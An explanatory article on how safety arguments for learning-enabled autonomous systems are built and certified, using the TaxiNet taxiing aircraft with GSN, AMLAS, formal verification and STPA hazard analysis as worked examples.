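# Safety arguments for learning-enabled autonomous systems, and the role of formal and semi-formal analysis in their certification

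## Learning-enabled systems and what a certifier must be shown

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine, such as an aircraft, a road vehicle or a factory robot, that operates without constant human control and gets part of its behaviour from training on data. The trained part is called a learning-enabled component. In most present systems it is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A training algorithm adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The US defence research agency DARPA uses a wider definition in its *Assured Autonomy* programme, which includes components that keep learning during operation. Certification work has dealt mainly with networks whose weights stay fixed after training.

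Failures of these systems can kill people, so developers in aviation and many other industries need an authority's approval before putting one into service. Certification is the authority's formal finding that a system meets the applicable rules. The software rules date from a time when people wrote programs line by line. According to Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, civil aviation certification is based on the idea that engineers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Nobody knows how to do that for a neural network that finds a painted line in a camera image. Developers therefore seek other support for their safety claims from structured hazard studies, proofs about the network or the machine around it, run-time checks and statistics.

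### The taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for the DARPA programme, steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the aircraft and the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line's. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

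*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes one version of the network, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Many analysis tools cannot handle networks that large, so researchers also work with a much smaller one. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses images of 8 by 16 pixels and a network with 32 units in three hidden layers. The aircraft, a simulated Cessna 208B, taxis at 5 metres per second, and its camera takes one picture a second.

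The controller can be very simple. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a single line, with p for the cross-track error, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The aircraft steers back against whatever errors the network reports. Its motion over a short time step Δt, at speed v and with a distance L between front and back wheels, follows from

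p ← p + vΔt sin θ  and  θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

A certifier can inspect everything in these equations, but the difficulty is in the network that supplies p and θ. Recent work still uses this example, including *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025).

### Hazards, claims and levels

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. For the taxiing aircraft, the obvious hazard is running off the side of the pavement. Hitting an obstacle is another, which Asaadi and colleagues set aside as a separate matter. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. Fremont and colleagues wrote down something close to an ODD for their simulator: 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud, with or without rain, and a starting position within 8 metres of the line with a heading within 30 degrees of the line's direction.

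The developer presents a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of safety engineers, describes a safety case as a way of bringing many separate products of design work into one narrative. A safety case is built from claims, which are true-or-false statements that need support. "The aircraft does not veer off the sides of the runway" is a claim about safety. Asaadi and colleagues treat "The aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline" as a claim about reliability. It supports the safety claim because an aircraft near the centreline is less likely to leave the runway.

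The assurance level, a grade based on the harm a failure could cause, determines how much support a developer must supply. In DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the levels run from A, where failure would be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*). The road-vehicle scale runs the other way, from A up to D. According to itemis' *ISO 26262*, a software vendor's guide to the road standard, engineers derive the grade from the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and how well people can control it. General industrial equipment has its own scale, the safety integrity levels (SIL).

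### Informal, semi-formal and formal analysis

Every notation has a syntax, which determines which expressions are well formed, and a semantics, which gives them meaning. In informal analysis, neither is fixed. For example, Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet is that the system should always track the centreline to within 1.5 metres. A reader has to work out which point of the aircraft this refers to, and whether "always" includes the first seconds of a run that starts away from the centreline.

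Semi-formal analysis has a fixed structure but leaves part of the meaning to human judgement; *Requirements Specification*, a set of lecture slides from UC Irvine, uses the term "loose semantics". A typical example is a fault tree, which has an unwanted event at the top, such as the aircraft leaving the pavement, and combinations of causes below it, joined by AND and OR gates. The gates have exact rules, but the boxes contain ordinary words, and only a person can decide whether "network misreads the centreline" includes the case of a shadow falling across it. Argument diagrams are semi-formal in the same way.

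A formal notation has a formal definition of both syntax and semantics, as *Formal Methods Overview* puts it. Fremont and colleagues translated Boeing's sentence into Metric Temporal Logic, a language for statements about what happens when:

□(CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the cross-track error and the box means "at every moment". A program can check any simulated run against this formula. Writing the formula also made the researchers decide how to treat runs that start away from the line, which the English version had left unclear. Many of the test runs began up to 8 metres off the line and would have failed at once, so for those the researchers wrote a weaker formula, ◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5), which requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the line at some point in the first ten seconds and then stay there.

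A formula can be precise and still state the wrong requirement. Asaadi and colleagues treat cross-track error (CTE) as a signed number, negative to the left of the line. Under that convention, □(CTE ≤ 1.5) would hold even for an aircraft standing in the grass on the left, so the formula would need the absolute value, □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5). A proof tool would not detect this mistake, because the error is in how the symbols correspond to the airfield.

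### How conventional assurance works

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe describes the conventional process for civil aircraft. Engineers gather requirements and carry out safety analyses, then use both to derive a functional specification, which is a precise relation between inputs and outputs. A program S is functionally correct if, whenever it starts in a state where a condition ψ holds, it ends in a state where the required condition φ holds. Anyone who can write down φ can also say what counts as misbehaviour. Goodloe calls such specifications actionable.

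The engineers then refine the specification into an architecture and the architecture into code, recording at each step which requirement each piece serves. This traceability lets a reviewer start from any line of code and find out why it is there.

In the last step, engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. The purpose, as Cofer (2020) puts it in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, is that the software should implement its requirements "and nothing else". If the tests cover every requirement but some code has never run, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains unintended functionality.

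The test coverage measure for the most critical airborne software is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program should brake only when the aircraft is moving and a monitor has raised an alarm. One test has both conditions true, a second has movement without an alarm, and a third has an alarm without movement. Only the first should apply the brakes, so comparing it with each of the others shows that either condition can change the outcome by itself. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this independent effect as what MC/DC adds to simpler measures.

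### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The first difficulty is writing a specification. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier of bird photographs, whose developer may have gigabytes of examples but no exact way to specify a hummingbird. TaxiNet's outputs are easier to specify because they are metres and degrees, and a simulator can supply the correct values. Its inputs are as hard to specify as the bird photographs. Nobody can state which arrays of pixels are views of a centreline from the right wing on a wet morning, so nobody can state on which inputs the network has to be right. The training set is used in place of that statement. Goodloe does not think every trained component has this problem. Engineers know how to build collision-avoidance logic by conventional means, so a network that replaces it can have an actionable specification, and he recommends starting with systems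 of that kind.

Traceability fails because no programmer chose the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the weights' values to particular functions. This matters for safety because, according to the abstract of the SoS-VO talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, an unintended behaviour in ordinary software belongs to an identifiable feature, such as a line of code, while in a trained system it may emerge from the data.

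Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in over 4,000 simulated runs, varying the weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft met the weaker, ten-second requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failing cases and gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every run passed, so the fault lay in the network. One cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon in clear weather. With shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared. A review of TaxiNet's code would not have revealed this problem, because nothing in the code refers to shadows. The researchers retrained the network on a wider range of images rather than changing the code. This raised the success rate to 82%, though the aircraft still left the runway in 3.9% of runs.

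A certifier learns almost nothing about an aircraft from full structural coverage of its neural network, because a single input can be enough to achieve it. The program that runs a network consists largely of loops of multiplication and addition, so every image goes through the same statements and only the numbers differ. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input gave 100% code coverage but pushed fewer than 10% of the neurons above their chosen activation threshold. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists the same problem among the hurdles for aviation.

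MC/DC does not make the method work for neural networks. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) observes that a network with a smooth activation function contains no branches, so one test satisfies the criterion. With the common ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, each neuron amounts to an if-then-else branch, and the paper calls MC/DC intractable because the branching possibilities grow exponentially. That seems too strong, because MC/DC needs each branch to go both ways, which a modest set of images might achieve. It does not require every combination of branches, of which the 32-unit network has more than four billion. But even full coverage would show only that each neuron had been on in one test and off in another, and no requirement is about neurons.

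Researchers have proposed coverage measures designed for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that a test set activates, or a version of MC/DC in which each neuron must independently affect the neurons of the next layer. According to *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), such measures should have a better chance of entering certification because they resemble the established ones. The resemblance may be superficial. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool a network, occur throughout the space that such criteria divide, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. A failure in a newly covered region may therefore be weak evidence that the criterion is useful. This problem has more to do with networks than with learning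 in general. Engineers can also train decision trees from data, and according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to them.

Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a set of low-level software requirements from which programmers write the code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, so the gaps in traceability and coverage matter only from Level C upwards.

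### The argument in five premises

Improving the network alone would not establish that the aircraft is safe. Troubitsyna and colleagues insist that safety is a property of a system, and call a safety metric for a machine-learning component a contradiction. One advantage of this view for the developer is that the aircraft as a whole has a clear requirement, to stay on the pavement, even though the network inside it has no complete specification. An argument that starts from that requirement needs five premises.

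1. Engineers have found the hazards and operating conditions, and the safety requirements follow from them. For TaxiNet the numbers already differ. Boeing's requirement is 1.5 metres, Asaadi and colleagues use 2 metres on the advice of professional pilots, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) counts as errors only deviations beyond 8 metres or 35 degrees. Somebody also has to think of the place where another runway crosses and the painted lines disappear, which is where the original TaxiNet veered off completely.

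2. The network has the required properties. A natural one would be that its estimate of position stays within a stated distance of the truth for every image that can arise in the ODD.

3. If the network has these properties, the whole system avoids the hazards. Suppose the network gets the heading right but always reports a cross-track error of p + e, where e is a constant mistake. The one-line controller steers until the reported error is zero, and the aircraft settles at p = −e: an estimate that is always 2 metres out puts the aircraft 2 metres off the line. Mistakes that change from image to image need a much longer analysis.

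4. A monitor and a fallback catch the network's failures. In the design that Cofer presents, separate estimates of position from GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing can trigger a command to slow down or halt. He also names the weak point, which is whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

5. What remains is rare enough. How rare depends on the harm, and the evidence is statistical, such as an estimated probability that the aircraft stays within its permitted offset.

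If a developer can show little about the network's own properties, the safety argument has to rely more on the monitor and the failure statistics.

The conclusion must also follow from the premises. Even true premises may fail to support it if they concern different things. A machine-checked proof about the 32-unit network does not by itself establish anything about a network with two million parameters, even when both steer the same model of aircraft along the same line. Similarly, a proof that the aircraft never strays more than 8 metres from that line supports the claim that it stays on the pavement only where the pavement extends far enough beyond 8 metres to hold the wheels. Someone has to measure the pavement at the airport to establish that.

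## How a safety argument is written down

A developer must set out the premises of a safety argument so that a certifier can find each claim, see what supports it and object to it. Safety cases used to be long prose reports. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell et al., 2020) cites the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster as cases with poor safety documents, and attributes this to the ambiguity of ordinary English. According to *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster et al., 2024), engineers now typically present the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

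### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (The SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body.) A diagram has six kinds of element, each with its own shape:

- A goal contains a claim.
- A strategy describes how a group of goals supports the goal above them.
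- A solution refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context gives the circumstances or definitions under which to read a goal or strategy.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- A justification explains why the author considers a goal or strategy acceptable.

There are two kinds of arrow. "SupportedBy" connects a goal to whatever supports it, and "InContextOf" attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications. The following small argument for the taxiing aircraft uses indentation instead of arrows.

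- G1, goal: The aircraft stays on the pavement while it taxis automatically.
  - C1, context: Surveyed taxiways of one airport, 6 am to 6 pm, with or without rain. Each run starts on the centreline.
  - S1, strategy: Argue from the aircraft's distance to the centreline.
    - J1, justification: Professional pilots advised a limit of 2 metres.
    - G2, goal: The pavement holds all wheels of an aircraft that is up to 2 metres off the centreline.
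      - Sn1, solution: Survey of the taxiways.
    - G3, goal: The aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline.
      - A1, assumption: The steering and brakes work as designed.
      - S2, strategy: Argue from the accuracy of the network's estimates, with a monitor as backup.
        - G4, goal: The controller keeps the aircraft within 2 metres of the centreline while the network's estimates are within 0.5 metres and 2 degrees of the truth.
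          - Sn2, solution: Proof about a model of the aircraft and controller.
        - G5, goal: The network's estimates are within 0.5 metres and 2 degrees of the truth.
          - Sn3, solution: Test results on images the developers had not seen.
        - G6, goal: If an estimate is less accurate than this, a monitor stops the aircraft before it is 2 metres off the centreline. (Undeveloped)

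"Undeveloped", which GSN shows as a small hollow diamond, means the author has not yet supplied the support. The tolerances in G4 are illustrative. With the one-line controller and angles in degrees, the aircraft would settle at most about 1.7 metres off the line under constant errors of 0.5 metres and 2 degrees, since 0.5 + 2 × 0.44/0.74 ≈ 1.7. This is within the limit, but the proof in Sn2 would also have to cover errors that change from image to image.

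### What the notation fixes

GSN restricts which elements may connect. A goal may be supported by other goals, a strategy or a solution. Only goals may support a strategy, so an author cannot attach a test report to it directly. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Each goal must be a single statement with a subject and a verb, and guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* adds that it should be unambiguous. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, so the daytime limit in C1 also applies to G5. A justification applies only to its own element.

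The arrows also have a fixed meaning. An author who draws G2 and G3 under G1 asserts that if both are true, G1 is true. The reader decides whether that is correct. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

Software can check the rules about arrows and loops. It can also list an argument's assumptions, because SCSC's translation of GSN into a standard data format for such tools turns each assumption into a claim marked "assumed". But no program can determine from the diagram whether the steering and brakes work as designed. The boxes in the diagram still contain prose, so Ramakrishna and colleagues go too far when they write that GSN's graphics remove the ambiguities of prose. They are right to add that the notation has not improved the quality of the arguments themselves.

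The reader must also judge how strong the support is, because the same kind of arrow connects Sn2, a proof, and Sn3, a finite set of tests, to their goals. The arrows also don't show that G6 is a backup. In strict logic, G4 and G5 would be enough for G3. The author includes G6 because nobody can test every image, so G5 may be false, but the reader can learn this only from the wording of S2.

### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

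Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the main alternative to GSN, and its claims correspond to GSN's goals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument as a rule that leads from the evidence or lower claims to the claim above.

GSN authors may leave out the strategy, and many strategies are only labels, such as "argue over all hazards". A CAE author has to write down the rule. For G3 it might be "If the controller tolerates errors up to a certain size, and the network's errors stay below that size, the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the line." A critic can look for a case in which both conditions hold and the conclusion fails. A run that starts 5 metres off the line is one, so the rule needs a condition on the starting position, which the GSN version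 has in C1. As with GSN, people must still judge whether the rule is valid and whether the evidence deserves trust. Some researchers would turn the whole argument into a formal proof.

### Argument patterns

Many safety arguments have the same structure, so engineers reuse them as patterns, which are arguments with blanks. A small example is "{component} satisfies {requirement} in {environment}". The author instantiates a pattern by filling in the blanks for a particular system. Lee and colleagues distinguish a pattern, which handles one recurring problem, from a template, which lays out a complete case.

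A good pattern reminds the author of claims that are easy to forget, for example that the computer used for testing behaves like the one on the aircraft. It can also make a weak argument look complete, since an author can fill in every blank without checking whether the pattern suits the system.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known patterns for trained components come from York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides six patterns and a process for producing the evidence they need. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before operation, as TaxiNet does, and its example of a system description is the taxiing aircraft.

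| Stage | Main claim | Main evidence or product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements that engineers allocated to it, in the defined environment | Allocated requirements; descriptions of the system, component and environment |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements correctly translate the allocated ones, and the model satisfies them | Results of expert review or simulation |
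| 3. Data | The data for development and verification are sufficient | Data requirements and their justification; a log of how the team made the data; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each machine-learning safety requirement | Results of independent tests or proofs; verification log |
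| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its allocated requirements inside the real system | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour |

The scoping stage sets a requirement that does not depend on the technology. For the aircraft, it might be that the component locates the centreline accurately enough for the controller. In the requirements stage, engineers turn this into requirements they can measure on a network. Hawkins and colleagues insist on requirements for both performance and robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In their pedestrian example, a performance requirement is to place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position, and a robustness requirement is to recognise a person in any pose. Engineers can check the measurable requirements by simulating a component that meets them exactly and seeing whether the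 whole system stays safe. For the aircraft, they would feed the controller estimates with errors of up to 0.5 metres and 2 degrees and measure how far the aircraft strays from the centreline.

In the data stage, engineers check whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The number of combinations needed for completeness grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues take a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign and divide its conditions into seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They do not expect a real project to cover all of them, but they want it to record the gaps and explain why these do not matter. Engineers might have used such a list to find TaxiNet's problem with the aircraft's own shadow before testing, but only if the list combined time of day with cloud cover, because the shadow appears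 on clear afternoons.

The team trains the model in the learning stage and records its decisions. Different people then verify the model on data that the developers have never seen, because developers who know which images failed can train the model to handle those images without fixing the general weakness. In the deployment stage, engineers integrate the model with its sensors and computer and monitor assumptions that may fail in operation, such as good lighting.

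AMLAS covers only the learning-enabled component. Its top-level argument includes an explicit assumption that the allocated safety requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tell engineers to combine AMLAS with other standards, such as UL 4600 for autonomous products. York's companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system, starting from its operating context and hazardous scenarios. In the taxiing argument, engineers would use AMLAS to develop G5, and the other goals would belong to the system's safety case.

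### Where a formal proof enters

A proof enters an AMLAS argument in the verification stage. For each requirement, the author must choose testing, formal verification or both, and justify the choice. An author who chooses formal verification has to supply three things:

- a claim that the model satisfies a formally specified property, with the tool's result as evidence (G5.4 in the AMLAS numbering);
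- a justification that this property adequately expresses the safety requirement (J5.2);
- a claim that the formal model represents the behaviour of the trained network, and that the assumptions about the system and its environment hold (G5.8).

Suppose a sound verifier proves that, for each of 1,000 test images, changing every pixel by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the estimated position by less than 0.1 metres. The first claim then has excellent support. The justification is weak, because the safety requirement concerned the estimate's distance from the true position, and an estimate that is 3 metres wrong can still be stable. A shadow also changes many pixels by far more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues similarly object that robustness to pixel changes of 0.06 on a single image is little evidence of how the network performs in rain.

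The third item is often the hardest, and the published pattern does not develop it. Wei and colleagues argue that proving properties of a formal model is never enough by itself, because a separate validation argument must connect the model to the real hardware and software. A certifier who receives a proof about a network should therefore spend most of the review on the translation and the model, which the verifier has not checked.

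### SMIRK and SimLingo

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. The process yields 34 "safety evidence artifacts", but that number overstates the evidence. In the AMLAS list, twelve are argument patterns, six blank and six filled in, and four are inputs from the wider project, such as the system description. The remaining 18 include requirements, datasets, logs, test results and the model itself. The title is also broader than the safety case, which covers only one component of the braking system.

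*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) deals with a newer kind of system, SimLingo, which drives a simulated car with a vision-language-action model. This single network takes in camera images and plain-language instructions, and produces driving actions and a conversational text commentary. Taking instructions creates a hazard that TaxiNet does not have, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it.

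Yu and colleagues began with a standard automotive hazard study. They listed five functions of the system, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each combination, they considered what would happen if the function failed and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Conventional studies cover only hazardous events, but the team added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

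They turned the results into two GSN patterns. The Reject Instruction pattern is for arguing, situation by situation, that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern is for arguing that it follows safe ones. The top goal of the SimLingo case is that the system is sufficiently safe to use. Its contexts limit this claim to the CARLA driving simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

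The patterns identify what a developer has to show, but they are not evidence that SimLingo can meet those requirements. The paper reports no trial of how often the car refuses a dangerous instruction, and the procedure for building the case simply takes suitable evidence for each lowest-level goal from the system's documents. Part of the reason given for accepting safe instructions is that the simulator gives penalty points to a car that does not reach its destination. A better safety reason would be that ignoring a passenger who shouts "stop" can kill someone. Yu and colleagues conclude that the danger of an instruction depends heavily on context, so "turn left now" has to count as safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Sorting driving into nine situations captures that context only coarsely.

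### Keeping a case current

A safety case describes one version of a system. When Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet, the old test results no longer described the network. In the argument above, retraining removes the support for G5 but does not affect the pavement survey. The proof under G4 also still holds, because it covers any estimates within the tolerances, whichever network produces them. If engineers change the controller instead, the proof no longer holds, but the image tests remain useful. A well-structured argument can therefore save a great deal of repeated work.

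Someone still has to work out which claims a change affects. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found engineers do this mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of which evidence depends on which document. Their method, ACCESS, stores the argument as data linked to the design models, hazard analyses and proofs. When one of these changes, software can find the dependent claims and rerun some of the checks. They demonstrate ACCESS on an autonomous underwater vehicle and discuss using data from the vehicle in operation to evaluate parts of the case. A case that engineers or software update in this way is called a dynamic safety case.

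The links are not enough for some systems. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. The application's owner then cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes.

### The nuclear-inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for keeping an assurance case current from design through operation to later updates. Monitors would reopen a goal if an assumption failed or confidence in the goal fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would classify the goals as valid, invalid or uncertain and decide which evidence to renew first. So far the team has carried out only the design phase, on an illustrative robot without a learned component.

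The robot patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A supervisory program called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors. The wrapper slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level. At a critical level, it stops the robot until people retrieve it.

The researchers used two model checkers, which are programs that examine every reachable state of a model. One of them, FDR4, checks whether a model's behaviour stays within a specification. They drew the controllers as state diagrams, which another tool translated for FDR4. They also wrote assertions for FDR4 to check, for example that the robot visits its points in the right order and ignores operator commands in the two restricted modes. FDR4 confirmed that the wrapper's model, which has 209 states, can never get stuck and is deterministic.

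PRISM, the other model checker, calculates probabilities. In its model, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move and a 2% chance of critical radiation at each new point it reaches. The researchers wrote 17 properties, including the probability that the mission succeeds and the expected number of radiation exposures.

Only the PRISM results entered the argument automatically. When an engineer saves the file of properties, a plug-in runs PRISM, extracts the results and generates a GSN argument. The top goal is that the model satisfies the set of properties. Each property has its own goal below that, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. The researchers manually linked the FDR4 results and inserted the annotations that later monitoring would need. People wrote the models, chose the probabilities and formulated the properties. Someone would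 also have to argue that a robot whose model has these properties is safe in a real nuclear store.

One of the 17 properties has a formula that states the wrong requirement, as TaxiNet's did without the absolute value, and the plug-in has no means of detecting this. The paper describes the property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode. The formula beside it is

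P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 & sw = 2)]

where F means "at some point", rad = 2 is critical radiation and sw = 2 is the emergency mode. This requires every mission, with probability 1, to encounter critical radiation and enter the emergency mode. But with a 2% chance at each of four points, more than nine missions in ten never encounter critical radiation at all. The formula is therefore false of the printed model, even if the wrapper works perfectly. A formula closer to the description would be □(rad = 2 → ◇ sw = 2), which requires the emergency mode to follow whenever critical radiation occurs.

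## Semi-formal analysis of hazards and operating conditions

A safety case can only address hazards that somebody has thought of. Engineers look for hazards and their causes with structured studies, the most established of which start from a component failure.

### Fault trees and failure modes

Engineers build a fault tree from the top down. They ask what could directly bring about the unwanted event, and connect the answers with an OR gate if any one of them is enough or an AND gate if all must occur together. They repeat the question for each answer until they reach events whose frequency they can estimate. A very small tree for the taxiing aircraft is:

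aircraft leaves the pavement = steering jams OR (network's estimate is badly wrong AND monitor fails)

Suppose the estimate is badly wrong in 1 run out of 1,000 and the monitor fails in 1 out of 100. If the two events are independent, the AND gate's probability is their product, 1 in 100,000. But if the monitor uses the same camera, low sun could cause both failures, and the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

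Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from fault tree analysis. Engineers list every component and the ways it can fail, then trace the effect of each failure on the whole system. If the camera delivers no picture, the network has no input and the aircraft should stop. If the camera keeps delivering an old picture, the effect is worse, because the controller keeps steering by an outdated position. Engineers then rank the failures, usually by severity, frequency and ease of detection, to decide which to deal with first. FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so it can miss combinations that a fault tree would show.

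Both methods have trouble with accidents in which no component fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but had not included them in the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, makes the same criticism of fault trees, FMEA and related methods, which follow a linear chain of events and may miss unsafe interactions between components.

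A network that misreads a shadow is a similar case, since its computer carries out every multiplication correctly. Engineers can still write "network's estimate is wrong" in a fault tree or an FMEA table, but neither method identifies shadows as a cause. The probability they assign to this error is also less reliable than a valve's failure rate, because it holds only for a particular mix of weather, light and places, and changes when the aircraft moves to another airport.

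### STPA on the taxiing aircraft

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding unsafe control rather than failures. The controllers can be software, pilots or organisations.

Engineers first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to people and damage to the aircraft. They then name the hazards, assuming worst-case environmental conditions. One of the handbook's examples, "Aircraft leaves designated taxiway, runway, or apron on ground", fits TaxiNet. Leveson and Thomas do not allow a hazard to mention a component, because naming one would narrow the search too early. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must stay on the pavement.

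In the second step, engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of all commands and feedback. TaxiNet's controller sends steering angles to the wheels, and the camera and network send back estimates of the cross-track error p and the heading error θ. A pilot or monitor above the controller can order a stop. In STPA, the controller's process model is its information about the aircraft, which for TaxiNet consists of these two estimates. The diagram shows that the controller has no second source for either estimate, which is a weakness.

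The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Engineers consider four ways each command can be unsafe.

| Steering command | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not steer left while the aircraft drifts off to the right |
| Given | The controller steers right while the aircraft is to the right of the line and parallel to it |
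| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller steers back only when the aircraft is already more than 2 metres off the line |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps steering left after the aircraft has returned to the line |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". That claim can only apply to the ways a command can be wrong. Engineers supply the contexts in the right-hand column, and no proof shows that those are complete.

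In the last step, engineers work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. In one scenario for the second row, the aircraft is 1.5 metres to the right of the line and parallel to it on a clear day shortly after noon. Its shadow enters the picture, and the network outputs a position 1 metre to the left of the line. With the true position, the controller would set a steering angle of −0.74 × 1.5 = −1.1 degrees, a turn to the left. With the network's output, it sets +0.74 degrees and steers the aircraft further to the right. Engineers also look for scenarios in which a correct command has the wrong effect, for example because the wheels slide on wet paint.

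The results become requirements. The unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller, which must not steer right when the aircraft is to the right of the line and parallel to it. The scenario leads to requirements for other parts of the system:

- The training and test images must include the aircraft's shadow.
- The network's estimates must stay accurate when the shadow is in the picture.
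- A monitor that does not depend on the camera must be able to stop the aircraft.

This scenario is easy to write with hindsight, since Fremont and colleagues had already found the shadow problem in simulation. STPA would have led engineers to ask what could make the feedback wrong, but they would still have needed to know how the pictures look at noon. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, finds that none of the studies it covers applies STPA to anything smaller than a whole component. It proposes a more detailed version, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on emergency braking systems, one of which uses a network trained by trial and error. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps. Both proposals suggest that the last step of STPA depends heavily on the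 analyst.

### Harm without a fault

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the vehicle deviate from it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) added ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), for hazards that arise without such faults. It notes that the typical causes of these hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its concepts also fit the taxiing aircraft.

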